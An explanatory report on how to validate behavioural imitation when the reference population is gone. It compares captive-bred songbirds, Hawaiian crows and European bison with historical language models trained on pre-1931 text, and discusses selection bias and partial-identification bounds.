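# Validating behavioural imitation when the reference population no longer exists

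## What does it mean to imitate a population that is gone?

Behavioural imitation is when a learner comes to act the way some other group acts. The learner can be an animal, like a young songbird that picks up the song of the older males around it, or a machine, like a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) that picks up the habits of the people whose writing it trains on. Validating the imitation means finding out how good it is, normally by comparing the copy with the original. This is difficult when the original has died out, left almost no trace, or changed in the meantime. Conservation biologists face this problem when they breed animals for release in places where the wild way of life has been lost. Historians and social scientists face it when they ask a model to answer as people of another century would have.

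The regent honeyeater is a critically endangered Australian songbird with an estimated wild population below 250. Zoos started a breeding colony from nestlings in 1995, so the colony's young males had no older wild males to copy. They apparently learned from one another, and grew up singing a song unlike any wild one. *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* (Appleby, Langmore and colleagues, 2026) describes an effort to teach zoo males the song that dominated in the Blue Mountains of New South Wales. During that effort, the song effectively disappeared from the wild, where most males now sing a shortened version with half the syllables. A zoo male that sings the old song perfectly therefore matches some recordings and a few captive birds, but hardly any wild ones.

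The chatbot talkie is a historical language model, meaning one trained only on text written before a chosen date. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931. They built it from scratch because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports, telling a present-day model to behave as if it knew nothing after some date does not reliably remove the later knowledge. A user can ask talkie how to decline a dinner invitation and get a reply in the manner of the time. It is harder to say whether anyone in 1930 would have replied like that, since hardly anyone who was an adult then is alive to read it. *Chronologic* (2026), a study of how well models represent the past, states that there is no easy way to check whether such output is accurate or a caricature.

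### Populations, distributions and samples

*"Population" in Biology and Statistics*, by Bertoldi and Pence, distinguishes two meanings of the word. Biologists usually mean a group of organisms that interbreed and affect one another. Statisticians mean the whole that a sample is supposed to tell us about, which may be hypothetical and need not consist of organisms. A population in the biological sense ends when its members die, but one in the statistical sense does not. For example, "all the letters that people in Boston wrote in 1875" is still a definite collection, even though most of the letters have been destroyed. A claim about the dead can therefore be true or false even when nobody can check it.

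The reference population is the group of animals or people whose behaviour an imitator is meant to reproduce. The reference distribution is how often each behaviour occurs in that population, in each situation. Suppose that when males of some bird species meet a rival at dawn, they sing the full song seven times in ten, give a short call twice, and stay silent once. Those three frequencies are part of the reference distribution, as are the frequencies at the nest, which may be quite different. Someone has to decide which individuals, years and situations to include, and a different decision gives the imitator a different target.

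A sample is the part of a population's behaviour that someone observed. If the sample is random, statisticians can work out how far off it is likely to be. But the surviving record (the recordings, texts, bones or measurements that remain from a population) is rarely a random sample. *Chronologic* calls the written record a biased sample of past behaviour. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth report a related warning from a contributor to a Zurich workshop, who argued that which archives survive, what people choose to digitise and which languages dominate all shape what a historical model learns.

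Fidelity is how closely an imitator's behaviour matches the reference distribution for a stated purpose. The purpose matters because a zoo bird's song could be close enough to attract a mate and still be wrong in ways that a sound analyst would spot at once.

### How imitation training works

Imitation training adjusts a learner so that its behaviour becomes more like demonstrated behaviour. For a language model, the demonstrations are texts, and the behaviour to copy is the choice of the next token. For example, the training text might be an etiquette manual containing the words "A gentleman removes his". The model assigns a probability to every token that could follow, perhaps 60% to "hat", 10% to "gloves" and much less to "helmet". The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token the author actually wrote.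 The penalty is about 0.5 if that token was "hat" and 2.3 if it was "gloves". The procedure changes the model's parameters slightly to reduce the penalty, then moves on to the next token, repeating this billions of times.

Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole text, so adding up the penalties gives minus the logarithm of that. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write the resulting objective in a form equivalent to this one:

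$$L(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\,[-\log Q(x)]$$

Here *x* is a demonstration, *P* is the distribution the demonstrations come from, *Q(x)* is the probability the imitator gives to *x*, and 𝔼 is an average. Training minimises the plain average of −log *Q(x)* over the *n* available demonstrations.

A small example shows why this produces imitation. Imagine birds that sing a long song 80% of the time and a short one 20% of the time. An imitator that gives each song 50% has an average penalty of 0.69, using natural logarithms. One that gives the long song 99% has an average penalty of 0.93, because its penalty for each short song is 4.6. The lowest possible average is 0.50, and only an imitator that gives the songs 80% and 20% reaches it. That 0.50 comes from the birds' own unpredictability, which training cannot remove. An imitator that gave the short song zero probability would have an infinite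 penalty. This is why *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) describes the measure as one of coverage, because a model that does well on it has to assign probability to as much of the reference distribution as it can, including the rare parts.

The formula is general. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, point out that next-token prediction is a special case of behaviour cloning, the simplest method for training a machine to copy an expert's recorded choices, such as a driver's steering. Their analysis explicitly assumes that the demonstrations are independent draws from the distribution the learner is supposed to acquire. That may be roughly true of a hired driver in a test car. But printers, libraries and house fires had filtered the text of the 1870s long before any training began, so the *P*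 in the formula is the distribution of the surviving text, and the objective does not refer to the people who produced it.

Two further limits apply even when the demonstrations are good. First, a model continues real text during training but its own text in use, so small errors can compound, much as a self-driving car drifts slowly off the road. Rohatgi and colleagues attribute this to models that are not expressive enough to represent the target. For these models, the damage can grow with the length of the output, whereas a model class that contains the true distribution can avoid this. Second, a model that has learned how often people mention birthdays, and in what form, will produce plausible birthdays, but they may be false. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, one should expect a model straight after this kind of training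 to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This matters for a thin record because many of the facts in it appear only once.

Most chatbots then go through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. The makers of talkie turned sources such as etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks into pairs of instructions and responses, to teach a model that had only continued documents to answer questions. This stage can keep the original objective of imitating text and change only the examples. But developers often then reward answers that a judge prefers, which no longer trains the model to match how often different answers occur. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of its model GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the model's probabilities agreed well with how often it was right before this sort of training and less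 well after it. That loss may be acceptable in a chatbot that helps with homework if people prefer its answers, but a chatbot meant to show how opinions were spread across a vanished public needs to reproduce their frequencies.

### The ordinary held-out test

The standard way to check whether a model has learned a pattern rather than memorised its examples is the held-out test, which uses examples from the same source that were kept out of training. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes this as one simple trick in which developers split the data, do anything they like with the training part, and rank models on the other part. A model that has merely memorised its training texts will have low penalties on those texts and high penalties on the held-out ones.

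Held-out test examples should be used only once. University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting* gives the example of a student with 1,000 items, 900 for training and 100 for testing, whose method scores 64% against a rival's 68%. The student changes a setting and gets 62%, keeps going, and reaches 77% after eight experiments. Some of that gain may be luck in the choice of settings, and the student can no longer use the 100 items to measure how much.

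The test measures performance on "new data from the same source", as a lecture from ML Foundations (2021) puts it. Doing well on it is a real but limited achievement. The Max Planck essay reports that when researchers moved image-recognition models from one dataset to another, the models' ranking mostly held up but their scores did not, even between similar datasets. A stable ranking is enough for choosing between two models, but judging how close a model comes to the people of 1930 requires the score itself, and for those people rather than for the archive.

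### Rearing, releasing and replacing animals

In conservation, captive rearing means raising young animals in a zoo or breeding centre instead of among wild adults. This affects behaviour because many animals rely on social learning, which *Animal culture* (Brakes, Aplin and colleagues, 2025) defines as learning from others. Breeders can keep a bloodline going for decades but still lose what the parents would have taught. According to the review *Social learning and culture in birds*, biologists have long known that captive breeding often leads to such losses.

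The *Guidelines for Reintroductions and Other Conservation Translocations* (2013) of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) define reintroduction as releasing a species inside its native range, in an area from which it has disappeared, to re-establish a viable population. If some of the species still live in the area, as with the honeyeater, the release is called reinforcement. The distinction matters for validating behaviour because only reinforcement provides wild residents to compare the released animals with.

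Rewilding aims more broadly to restore whole ecosystems, including their communities and natural processes, to something close to their state before people disrupted them, and then to manage them as little as possible. Green Network Asia's *Supporting Rewilding to Reverse Ecological Crisis* lists the return of key species among rewilding's methods. The goal may be to reproduce grazing or predation, whichever species does it.

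A proxy species is a living or engineered animal used in place of an extinct one. Breeders have selected cattle for the size and colour of the aurochs, their extinct wild ancestor, and plains zebras for the coat of the quagga, an extinct subspecies. IUCN's *Guiding Principles on Creating Proxies of Extinct Species for Conservation Benefit* (2016) states that no current method will yield a faithful replica, in behaviour or anything else, and sets the goal as a functional equivalent that can restore lost ecological processes. This standard is much looser than matching the distribution of the extinct species' behaviour, and different in kind, because an animal could graze exactly as the extinct species did but court, fight and raise its young differently.

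### Four kinds of absence

When the reference population is alive and accessible, a researcher can ordinarily check an imitation in three ways. They can test it on held-out data, collect a fresh sample from the population, or compare the imitator and the original side by side in the same situation, for instance by asking a model and a group of people the same question. Which of these checks fails depends on how the population is absent.

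| Kind of absence | Animal example | Human example | Which ordinary check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gone but recorded | The old Blue Mountains song of the regent honeyeater | American fashion writers of the 1870s | Fresh sample and side-by-side comparison. The held-out test still runs, but only on the record that also supplied the training. |
| Gone and barely recorded | The behaviour of the dire wolf | Farm labourers of the 1870s who could not write | The held-out test as well: too little behaviour survives to train on, let alone to set aside. |
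| Still present but changed | Wild regent honeyeaters that now sing the clipped song | A town's residents today, standing in for those of 1960 | Fresh sample and side-by-side comparison both run, and both measure closeness to the wrong population. |
| Never existed | Engineered animals with a mix of traits that no species had | Voters in a country that exists only as a proposal | All three: there is no reference distribution to match. |

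The dire wolf shows how little evidence of an extinct population's behaviour can remain. In April 2025 Colossal Biosciences announced that it had re-created this extinct canid by editing the genes of grey wolves. Eleven days later the IUCN Canid Specialist Group replied with *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025), refusing to call the animals dire wolves or even proxies. One of its reasons, quoted in The Wildlife Society's *Are dire wolves back and what would that mean*, was that knowledge of the species' behaviour, appearance and ecology is "inherently limited" because the species is extinct; better gene editing would not remove that limit.

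The honeyeater appears in two rows of the table because it has two possible reference populations. The birds that sang the song of ten years ago are gone, but their song was recorded. Today's wild birds can still be studied, but their song has changed, so a zoo male that has learned the old song perfectly will score badly against them. The choice of reference population comes before any measurement and can reverse its result. Of the four kinds, a changed population is probably the most likely to mislead, because researchers can still collect recordings and run the statistics without any visible sign that the results describe the wrong population.

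This report compares animals with AI models to test whether the comparison holds. The works cited so far deal with one or the other. In both fields, a learner copies from the remnants of a population that is no longer there to correct it. But the comparison may be weak, because a young bird inherits much of its ability to learn song from ancestors it shares with the birds it should resemble, and a language model has no such inheritance. Also, nobody trains a proxy species on demonstrations of the extinct animal's behaviour, and breeders of the new "aurochs" selected mostly for appearance. Finally, a released bird has to feed itself and find a mate, so it can fail in ways its keepers never thought to measure, while a model of 1930 faces no such test. If release turns out to be the main way of validating animals, much less of what conservationists have learned will apply to AI models.

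## Does matching the surviving record show that the population is matched?

A model can match every letter that survives from a town and still be badly wrong about the town, because the people whose letters survive may have thought differently from their neighbours. Studying the letters more closely will not reveal the error. This follows from a short argument in probability theory that applies equally to birdsong and bones.

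### How survival changes the frequencies

Let *x* be a behaviour, such as approving of votes for women, and let *S* = 1 mean that the behaviour left a surviving record. Then *P(x)* is how common the behaviour was in the reference population, *P(S=1|x)* is the chance that someone who behaved in this way left a record of it, and *P(S=1)* is the share of the whole population that left a record. The frequency of the behaviour among the records follows from the definition of conditional probability:

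$$P(x \mid S=1) = \frac{P(x)\,P(S=1 \mid x)}{P(S=1)}$$

Given enough examples and a flexible enough model, imitation training on the surviving record moves the model towards the distribution of recorded behaviour, *P(x|S=1)*. This equals the distribution in the whole population, *P(x)*, only if every behaviour had the same chance of leaving a record. If supporters of votes for women were twice as likely as opponents to leave letters, an evenly divided town would leave an archive in which two thirds of the writers were supporters, and a well-trained model would reproduce that proportion.

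Correcting for this requires knowing who failed to leave letters, and the letters do not contain that. Imagine a town of 1,000 adults in 1875, of whom 200 left letters on the subject, 140 approving and 60 opposing. Three very different towns could have left the same letters:

| | Adults who approved | Share of them who left letters | Adults who opposed | Share of them who left letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
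| Town A | 700 | 20% | 300 | 20% |
| Town B | 140 | 100% | 860 | 7% |
| Town C | 940 | 15% | 60 | 100% |

Many different populations could have left the same record, provided each had enough people of every type to account for those recorded. If *R(x)* is the frequency of *x* in the record and *s* is the share of people who left records, a population with frequencies *P′(x)* could have left this record whenever *P′(x)* is at least *s·R(x)* for every *x*. A survival chance of *s·R(x)/P′(x)* would then produce the same record. A test that uses only records therefore cannot distinguish between these populations.

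Held-out letters do not help, since they survived in the same way as the letters used for training. They can even favour the wrong imitator. Suppose the real town is Town B, where 14% approved. An imitator faithful to the town would give approval a probability of 14% and have an average penalty of 1.42 on the held-out letters. An imitator that gave 70% would have the lowest possible penalty, 0.61, even though its estimate for the town would be 56 percentage points too high.

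### What the record can still rule out

The letters do provide some evidence about approval in the town. The 140 known supporters make up 14% of the adults, and the 800 adults who left nothing may all have been opponents, all supporters, or any mix of the two. Approval was therefore somewhere between 14% and 94%.

In *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1988), Manski applied this reasoning to a survey of homeless people in Minneapolis. Interviewers spoke to 106 men in December 1985 and looked for them again six months later. They found 64, of whom 21 had a home. The share of all 106 with a home was therefore between 20%, if none of the 42 missing men had found one, and 59%, if all of them had. An analyst who assumed that the missing men resembled those found would have reported 33%. Economists call such a quantity partially identified, meaning that more than one value of it is compatible with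 the observed data (*A First Course in Causal Inference*, 2023).

For a yes-or-no question, the width of the range equals the share of people nobody observed. It was about 40 percentage points for the Minneapolis men and 55 for the women (17 of 31 were unobserved), and it is 80 for the imaginary town. For most of history it would be wider still. If 1% of people left a record and 70% of them approved, the true approval rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 99.7%.

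Claims about change are harder to support than claims about a single date because, as Manski shows, the range of possible changes is as wide as the ranges for the two dates combined. Suppose 20% of the same town had also left letters in 1850, and 40% of those writers approved. Approval among letter-writers would then have risen by 30 points in 25 years. Given only these letters, approval in the whole town could have fallen by as much as 74 points or risen by as much as 86.

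More letters of the same kind would not narrow these ranges. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows, from identification problems, which remain even in an infinitely large sample. If a historian reads 200 letters drawn at random from a huge archive and 70% approve, she can estimate the archive's approval rate to within about six percentage points. Reading 20,000 letters would reduce that margin to less than one point, but would add nothing about people outside the archive. The same limit applies to the 260 billion tokens behind talkie. To narrow the ranges, researchers need a new source from people who were missing from the record.

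*A First Course in Causal Inference* notes that Cochran tried such bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953 and abandoned them because they were often so conservative. No historian would believe that all 800 townspeople who left no letters agreed with one another, but ruling that out takes knowledge from outside the letters. Starting from the full range forces anyone who reports a narrower one to say what they have assumed. For example, suppose approval among people who left no letters differed from approval among those who did by at most 20 points. It was then between 50% and 90%, and the figure for the whole town lies between 54% and 86%. That is enough to conclude that most adults approved, if someone can defend the 20-point limit with evidence from outside the letters.

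Knowing why records are missing can also narrow the range. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) discusses a study of HIV in Malawi in which some people's status was missing because of careless data collection or because they had moved away. Treating those gaps as unrelated to infection narrowed the range. Similarly, suppose that another 400 adults in the town had written letters, and that a fire destroyed those letters regardless of their content. Letter-writers would then make up 60% of the town instead of 20%, still with 70% approving, and the range would shrink to between 42% and 82%. Archivists sometimes know about such fires, but they rarely know what people who never wrote would have written.

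### The case for historical models as evidence about minds

Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) nevertheless hope to learn about past populations in this way. In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, they propose giving historical models the questionnaires and experiments that psychologists give to living people. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it’s the 1800s* quotes their plans to compare how readily Vikings, ancient Romans and early modern Japanese cooperate in economic games, and to explore attitudes to gender roles among ancient Persians or medieval Europeans.

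Varnum makes the case more fully in a Scientific American interview, *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?* Psychologists who study the dead already depend on indirect evidence, such as marriage and crime records or the vocabulary of books, so an imperfect model could still be an improvement. Varnum also cites a study in which a present-day model's simulated answers to 70 large survey experiments correlated at about 0.9 with those of real people. Present-day models resemble Western and English-speaking populations more than others, apparently because those populations wrote much of the training text. Varnum infers that a model trained on different text would capture a different culture.

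The impressive 0.9 comes from living people, whom researchers could question. The resemblance to Western populations is stronger support for the proposal, but it also reveals a problem. If a model resembles whoever wrote its training text, a Roman model will resemble the Romans who wrote and whose work later copyists thought worth preserving. The Vikings are even harder to model, because they left mostly short runic inscriptions, and the sagas about them come largely from Icelanders writing centuries later.

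Göttlich and colleagues worry about a different problem with existing methods, hindsight. A historian studying the Munich Agreement of 1938 cannot set aside knowledge of the war that followed, and training on modern text gives a model the same hindsight. They train their model, Ranke-4B, only on texts from before fixed dates, and they hope that such models will extend measures of attitudes backwards in time "in a rigorous and quantifiable way". A cutoff date is a sensible remedy for hindsight, but it does not address selection, because texts free of later knowledge can still come from a small part of the population.

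Both groups concede much of this. In a passage that Popular Science quotes, Varnum and colleagues write that surviving texts are "likely not representative samples" of a period's population because elites wrote most of them, which could make it hard to generalise. Varnum calls the problem "really vexing" in the interview. In a description of Ranke-4B that readers quoted on the forum Hacker News, Göttlich and colleagues say that their models do not perfectly mirror public opinion, because published text skews towards educated people and dominant viewpoints.

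The skew is easy to see in talkie. For the newsletter essay *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, a historian asked 70 copies of the model for their profession, age and place of residence. The personas they gave were overwhelmingly male and surprisingly often in London, with professions such as physician, journalist and gentleman, and they clearly don't resemble a random sample of English speakers from any year. When 100 copies were asked what year it was, the median answer was around 1860, although the training text runs to the end of 1930. Some of this may come from fine-tuning, which used etiquette manuals that, according to the essay, pull the chatbot towards late Victorian polite society.

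### Three levels of claim

*What Do Historical Language Models Model?* takes a stronger position than either group. It argues that these models represent the structure of surviving archives, which literacy, genre and preservation have biased, and do not simulate past minds or populations at all. The paper proposes a "validity ladder" that separates textual, discursive and population-level claims, so that researchers can ask which kind a model's output supports.

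The imaginary town illustrates the three kinds of claim. "Most of the surviving letters on the subject approve of votes for women" is a textual claim, and a held-out test is good evidence that a model has learned it. "Supporters in the 1870s usually argued from taxation" is most naturally a discursive claim, about how people argued at the time. It covers letters that have since disappeared, and perhaps speeches, so it needs the further assumption that the lost material resembled what survives. "Most adults in the town approved" is a population-level claim, which also needs an assumption about people who never joined the argument. A single sentence from a chatbot can prompt all three claims without showing which of them it supports. The same caution applies to a high score on *Chronologic*, a benchmark that measures capability at period language and inference.

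Researchers can do useful work without showing that a model matches the past population. In *Time Machine Experiments*, 240 participants talked either to talkie or to a modern model, then tried to predict how that model would judge morally contested situations. People tend to think that past societies were more moral than the present one, and this tendency weakened more among participants who talked to talkie. The paper states that such conversations do not establish what people in the past believed. Its main result would hold even if talkie were a caricature, because the result concerns people alive today. But the experiment cannot show whether participants ended up with a more accurate view of the 1920s.

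Another option is to choose a smaller reference population. The description of Ranke-4B invites readers to imagine interviewing thousands of "educated individuals from 1913". This is much more modest than interviewing the whole public of 1913, and a smaller share of the group went unrecorded. That share would be smaller still for published authors, many of whose books survive. But we would then learn only about authors, which may be what a history of ideas needs but is not much use for finding out how farm labourers felt about empire.

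### Can reweighting repair the bias?

Survey researchers routinely correct skewed samples with weights. If a poll reaches too few young people, the pollster counts each young respondent more heavily. Varnum suggests something similar for historical models in the Scientific American interview. He says psychologists know a good deal about how social class affects people today, so they could fine-tune a model, or weight its answers, to allow for the missing classes.

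Suppose the town's 1,000 adults were 100 gentry and 900 labourers. Among the 200 letter-writers, 80 were gentry, of whom 68 approved (85%), and 120 were labourers, of whom 72 approved (60%). The gentry make up 40% of the archive but only 10% of the town. Weighting each class by its true size gives 0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 60%, or 62.5%, instead of the archive's 70%. This is probably an improvement, because it corrects a visible imbalance.

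But the range is still 14% to 94%. The weighting assumes that the 780 labourers who did not write held the same mix of opinions as the 120 who did, and a labourer who wrote letters about votes for women in 1875 may have been unusual. To correct for selection completely, one would have to divide the frequency of each opinion in the record by the chance that someone who held it left a record. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) explains that when this chance depends on the opinion itself, it generally cannot be worked out from the data, because that would require the missing answers. Surveys of living people have the same problem. According to *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance under Survey Nonresponse with Panel Data* (2024), survey designers mostly use weights that assume people fail to respond at random, although this is implausible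 for voluntary surveys. If a class left no records at all, weighting cannot correct for its absence.

Importing the effects of class from modern research also assumes that being poor changed people's opinions in 1875, or in ancient Rome, in roughly the way it does now. Varnum hopes to use historical models to test whether psychological patterns found today are universal. A model corrected this way cannot provide evidence that class had similar effects in the past, because the correction assumes that it did. The correction may well affect the results for other patterns too.

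Researchers might instead skip the weights and ask the model to answer as a labourer. This amounts to imputation, which means filling gaps in a dataset with invented but plausible values. In *Inference with Imputed Data: The Allure of Making Stuff Up*, Manski (2022) argues that missing data has no general cure and that what one can learn depends on which assumptions are credible in the case at hand. A historical model's answer draws on the few labourers who wrote and the many novelists, clergymen and journalists who wrote about labourers, so although it may be vivid, it contains no new observation of a labourer.

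Weights are more useful when the researcher also states how wrong they might be. If, within each class, people who left no letters differed from those who did by at most 10 points, approval in the town lay between 54.5% and 70.5%. A reader who finds 10 points too optimistic can use 30 instead. Varnum's other suggestion, comparing a model's answers with different historical sources, is better still because it adds independent traces. These are evidence that was not in the training text and came from a different process. A local ballot, for instance, would have different biases from the letters.

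### Refugee species

Conservationists have argued about a similar problem with the European bison. By the early twentieth century, the last lowland bison lived in the forest of Białowieża, which Polish kings and then Russian tsars had kept largely undisturbed for hunting. National Wildlife Federation's *Return of a Native* recounts that a poacher shot the last wild one there in 1919 and that the first successful release of captive-bred animals followed in 1952. The article calls the forest "ideal bison habitat", a natural conclusion about the place where the animal survived longest.

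Kerley, Kowalczyk and Cromsigt (2012), in *Conservation implications of the refugee species concept and the European bison*, question this inference. They define a refugee species as one that can no longer reach its best habitat and survives only in poorer places, at lower density and with lower fitness. Such a species may be hard to recognise without information about where it lived before. Nelson Mandela University's *More awareness needed of biodiversity crisis* summarises Kerley's argument that managers treat the bison as a forest animal, although its teeth, diet, behaviour and evolutionary history are those of a grazer that thrives in open grassland. In the formula, *x* is living in a certain habitat and *S* = 1 means surviving there. Royal protection made bison much more likely to survive in one forest, and later observers mistook the survivors' habits for those of the species.

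Not everyone accepts this account. *Reconstructing range dynamics and range fragmentation of European bison* (2012) fitted a statistical model to bison occurrences from the last 8,000 years and found that the animals thrived in both broadleaved and coniferous forest. Critics replied that people had already pushed bison into marginal habitat by the start of that period. If so, the model described the habitat bison had been confined to, and older records of the same kind would only have confirmed it. In *Refugee species* (2012), the modellers answered that they found no evidence that human pressure before then had determined where bison lived. In *European Bison as a Refugee Species?*, Bocherens, Hofman-Kamińska and colleagues (2015) analysed isotopes in the bones of bison and other large herbivores from the Early Holocene (about 11,700 to 8,200 years ago), just before the period the model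 covered. Isotopes in bone reflect what an animal ate, so they can bear on the question without relying on where the last survivors lived. Kuemmerle, Perzanowski and Bleyhl were still replying to Kerley in 2020, in *European bison conservation must move beyond entrenched debates*.

If Kerley is right, the bison example also reveals a weakness in the bounds. A bison driven into a forest eats what it finds there, so the refuge changes the animals' behaviour as well as selecting which ones survive. Writing can likewise change the views people express. Someone in 1875 might have supported votes for women in a letter to a reforming aunt and opposed them at dinner. The 14% minimum for the town assumes that all 140 supporters meant what they wrote, and if some did not, even that figure is too high. Conservationists can put living bison on open grassland and see how they do, but nobody can now observe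 the townspeople in another setting.

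## What do captive-reared animals lose, and how can anyone tell?

Moving animals to a new setting can also help show whether captivity has destroyed a behaviour or only hidden it. Researchers have been able to look for this in the ʻalalā, or Hawaiian crow, a loud and highly social bird from the forests of Hawaiʻi Island. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *5-Year Review*, the last sighting of a bird from the original wild population was in 2002. By 2025 there were 110 birds in captivity and five that conservationists had released. Breeding centres saved the ʻalalā from extinction, but recordings of its calls suggest that it may have lost some of its behaviour in captivity.

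### Calls missing from the aviaries

Tanimoto, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *Changes in vocal repertoire of the Hawaiian crow*, compared over 18 hours of recordings of three of the last four wild pairs, made in the early 1990s, with 44 hours of recordings of three captive pairs. They sorted the calls by likely purpose into alarm, territorial broadcast, aggression, submission and courtship. The number and diversity of call types were about the same in both groups. But the captive recordings contained no territorial broadcast calls, which were common among the wild pairs and carry over a large area to mark a territory's boundaries. The wild birds also had twice as many alarm calls and called more often. Checking only the diversity of calls would not have revealed these differences.

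Six pairs is a very small sample. Even if all three wild pairs gave broadcast calls and none of the captive pairs did, the difference could be due to chance. If captivity had no effect and three of the six pairs happened to be callers, the chance that those three would be the wild ones is 1 in 20. Recording the same pairs for longer would not change that figure. The 44 hours of recordings are still some evidence about the three captive pairs themselves. If they had given broadcast calls at random moments, averaging one every 15 hours, the chance of recording none would have been about 5%. Real calls probably come in bouts, which makes the absence of calls somewhat weaker evidence.

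The recording methods differed too. *Vocal repertoire and signal characteristics of 'Alalā, the Hawaiian Crow* (2017) describes how the team recorded the captive pairs by leaving an automated recorder outside each aviary during the 2012 breeding season. Federal biologists made the wild recordings, according to Goldman in the podcast *Hawaiian Crows Ready for the Call of the Wild*. A biologist standing near a nest may provoke alarm calls, and may be more likely to start recording when the birds are noisy. Either effect could account for some of the difference in alarm calls and call rate, but neither explains why 44 hours of captive recordings contained no broadcast calls.

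### Four explanations for a missing behaviour

A reference distribution is specific to each situation, and a forest with rivals nearby is a different situation from an aviary. A call that is missing from the aviary could still be one the birds would give in the forest. There are at least four ways to explain the gap:

| Explanation | What it implies | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
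| Captive birds lost the call | They cannot give it, even with a territory to defend | Released birds defend territories but stay silent or use a different call |
| The aviary never prompted the call | They can give it but have no reason to | Birds that never heard the call give it once they have a territory |
| The samples differ by chance | Other captive pairs do give the call | Recordings of many more captive pairs |
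| The old recordings were unrepresentative | The last wild pairs called unusually often, or in an unusual way | Older recordings, or recordings from other parts of the range |

In Goldman's podcast, Tanimoto suggests that the calls wild and captive birds share are more innate, and that those that differ are socially learned. Goldman points out that captive birds have different territorial demands and face no predators, so one would expect them to make fewer calls about territory and predators. If that is right, the missing calls are poor evidence about learning, because an innate call could go unused in an aviary for years, and a learned one could survive there if older birds kept using it.

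Animals can have abilities that captivity gives them little occasion to use. In *Preliminary observations of tool-processing behaviour in Hawaiian crows*, Klump, Masuda and colleagues (2018) put food out of reach of captive ʻalalā and found that most of the adults spontaneously used sticks to get it. Someone who had only watched the birds eat from feeders would not have suspected this. Meerkats in zoos have kept their whole repertoire of alarm calls and their natural responses to danger, according to *Discrimination of Acoustic Stimuli and Maintenance of Graded Alarm Call Structure*, and became watchful or ran when they heard the calls alone. Researchers could play a rival's call to captive ʻalalā. A reply with the old broadcast call would show that the birds had not lost it, but silence would be ambiguous, since a bird with no territory may not care about a rival.

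The possibility that the old recordings were unrepresentative is the hardest to test, because the recorded birds are dead. A 1978 survey estimated that there were 76 wild ʻalalā, and by the early 1990s only four pairs remained. They lived in remnant habitat that, according to the Hawaii Department of Land and Natural Resources' *Release*, lacked a complex forest understory. Birds in such a small population may already have lost some of their calls. *A quieter forest* (Sherwood, 2019) describes this happening to three species of Hawaiian honeycreeper on Kauaʻi, whose songs became simpler and more alike as their numbers crashed. If the last wild ʻalalā had also lost calls, comparing captive birds with them would understate how much the species has lost.

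### What the released birds did

The releases provided a partial test. Conservationists released 11 young captive-bred ʻalalā in a reserve on Hawaiʻi Island in September and October 2017, and more over the next two years. No wild adults were left to teach them. By April 2018, project staff were checking whether the birds were recovering the species' old repertoire, they told Big Island Video News in *Vocalizations Of Released Hawaiian Crows Studied* (2018). As the males grew up, some began giving territorial broadcast calls at dawn from different parts of the forest, according to San Diego Zoo's *Territoriality*.

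For a master's thesis, *Using Vocalizations to Monitor How Captive Bred ˊAlalā (Corvus hawaiiensis) Are Adapting*, Justice (2022) followed 18 of the released birds until July 2020 and sorted 10,425 calls from 682 videos by the behaviour that accompanied each one. Territorial broadcast calls occurred at every stage of life. Juveniles and unpaired adults gave mostly submissive calls, while birds that had paired, including those later widowed, gave mostly territorial and aggressive ones. This is what one would expect if the birds simply had no reason to broadcast in the aviary.

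The released birds' territorial calls are not quite enough to show that the old call came back. Justice classified a call as a territorial broadcast by what the bird was doing, so a newly invented call would also have counted. The thesis reports no acoustic comparison with the recordings from the 1990s. The releases show that captive-reared birds can advertise a territory, but not whether a wild ʻalalā of 1992 would have recognised the call. Before the results were in, Tanimoto had asked in the podcast whether released birds would return to something like the old calls or produce completely different ones.

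Chance could explain part of the original gap. Alison Greggor of San Diego Zoo Global told Big Island Video News that the captive population had "fewer types" of alarm and territory calls, which is a weaker claim than having no territorial broadcasts. Some aviary birds outside the three recorded pairs may have given them. Observers can also easily miss calls. In Justice's recordings, the number of call types was still rising for every bird when recording ended, either because the birds were still learning or because nobody had yet heard their full repertoires.

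The alarm calls are harder to interpret. According to the conservation organisation Audubon, staff heard one released male give alarm calls as a hawk circled in 2020, and he was known for mobbing hawks. But the releases included training in predator avoidance, so the training, rather than the forest, may have restored this behaviour.

### Can survival settle it?

Survival after release is an obvious test of a captive-reared animal's behaviour, though perhaps not the best one. Three of the five ʻalalā released in 2016 died within a week. Of the 27 released from 2017 to 2019, 22 died, and staff returned the other five to captivity in 2020. Four pairs had formed and one had built a nest, but none produced young.

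These deaths do not show which behaviours were missing, or whether any were, because a bird with every habit of its wild ancestors might have died too. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service attributes seven of the deaths in the later releases to hawks. Hawks killed more birds as the released groups matured, possibly because the birds defended one another when young but not as adults. Three others died in cold, wet weather while staff were reducing their extra food, and all three tested positive for avian malaria.

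*The uses and implications of avian vocalizations for conservation planning* cites success rates of 31% for projects that moved wild animals and 13% for those that released captive ones. This difference fits the idea that captivity removes useful behaviour, but captive animals may also be less healthy, or belong to species that were already at greater risk. Australian National University's *Study shows the cost of captivity* (2022) gives examples of physical changes, such as captive-bred lions whose jaws have weakened from eating soft food. The researchers behind that review say it is still unclear how such changes affect the recovery of wild populations.

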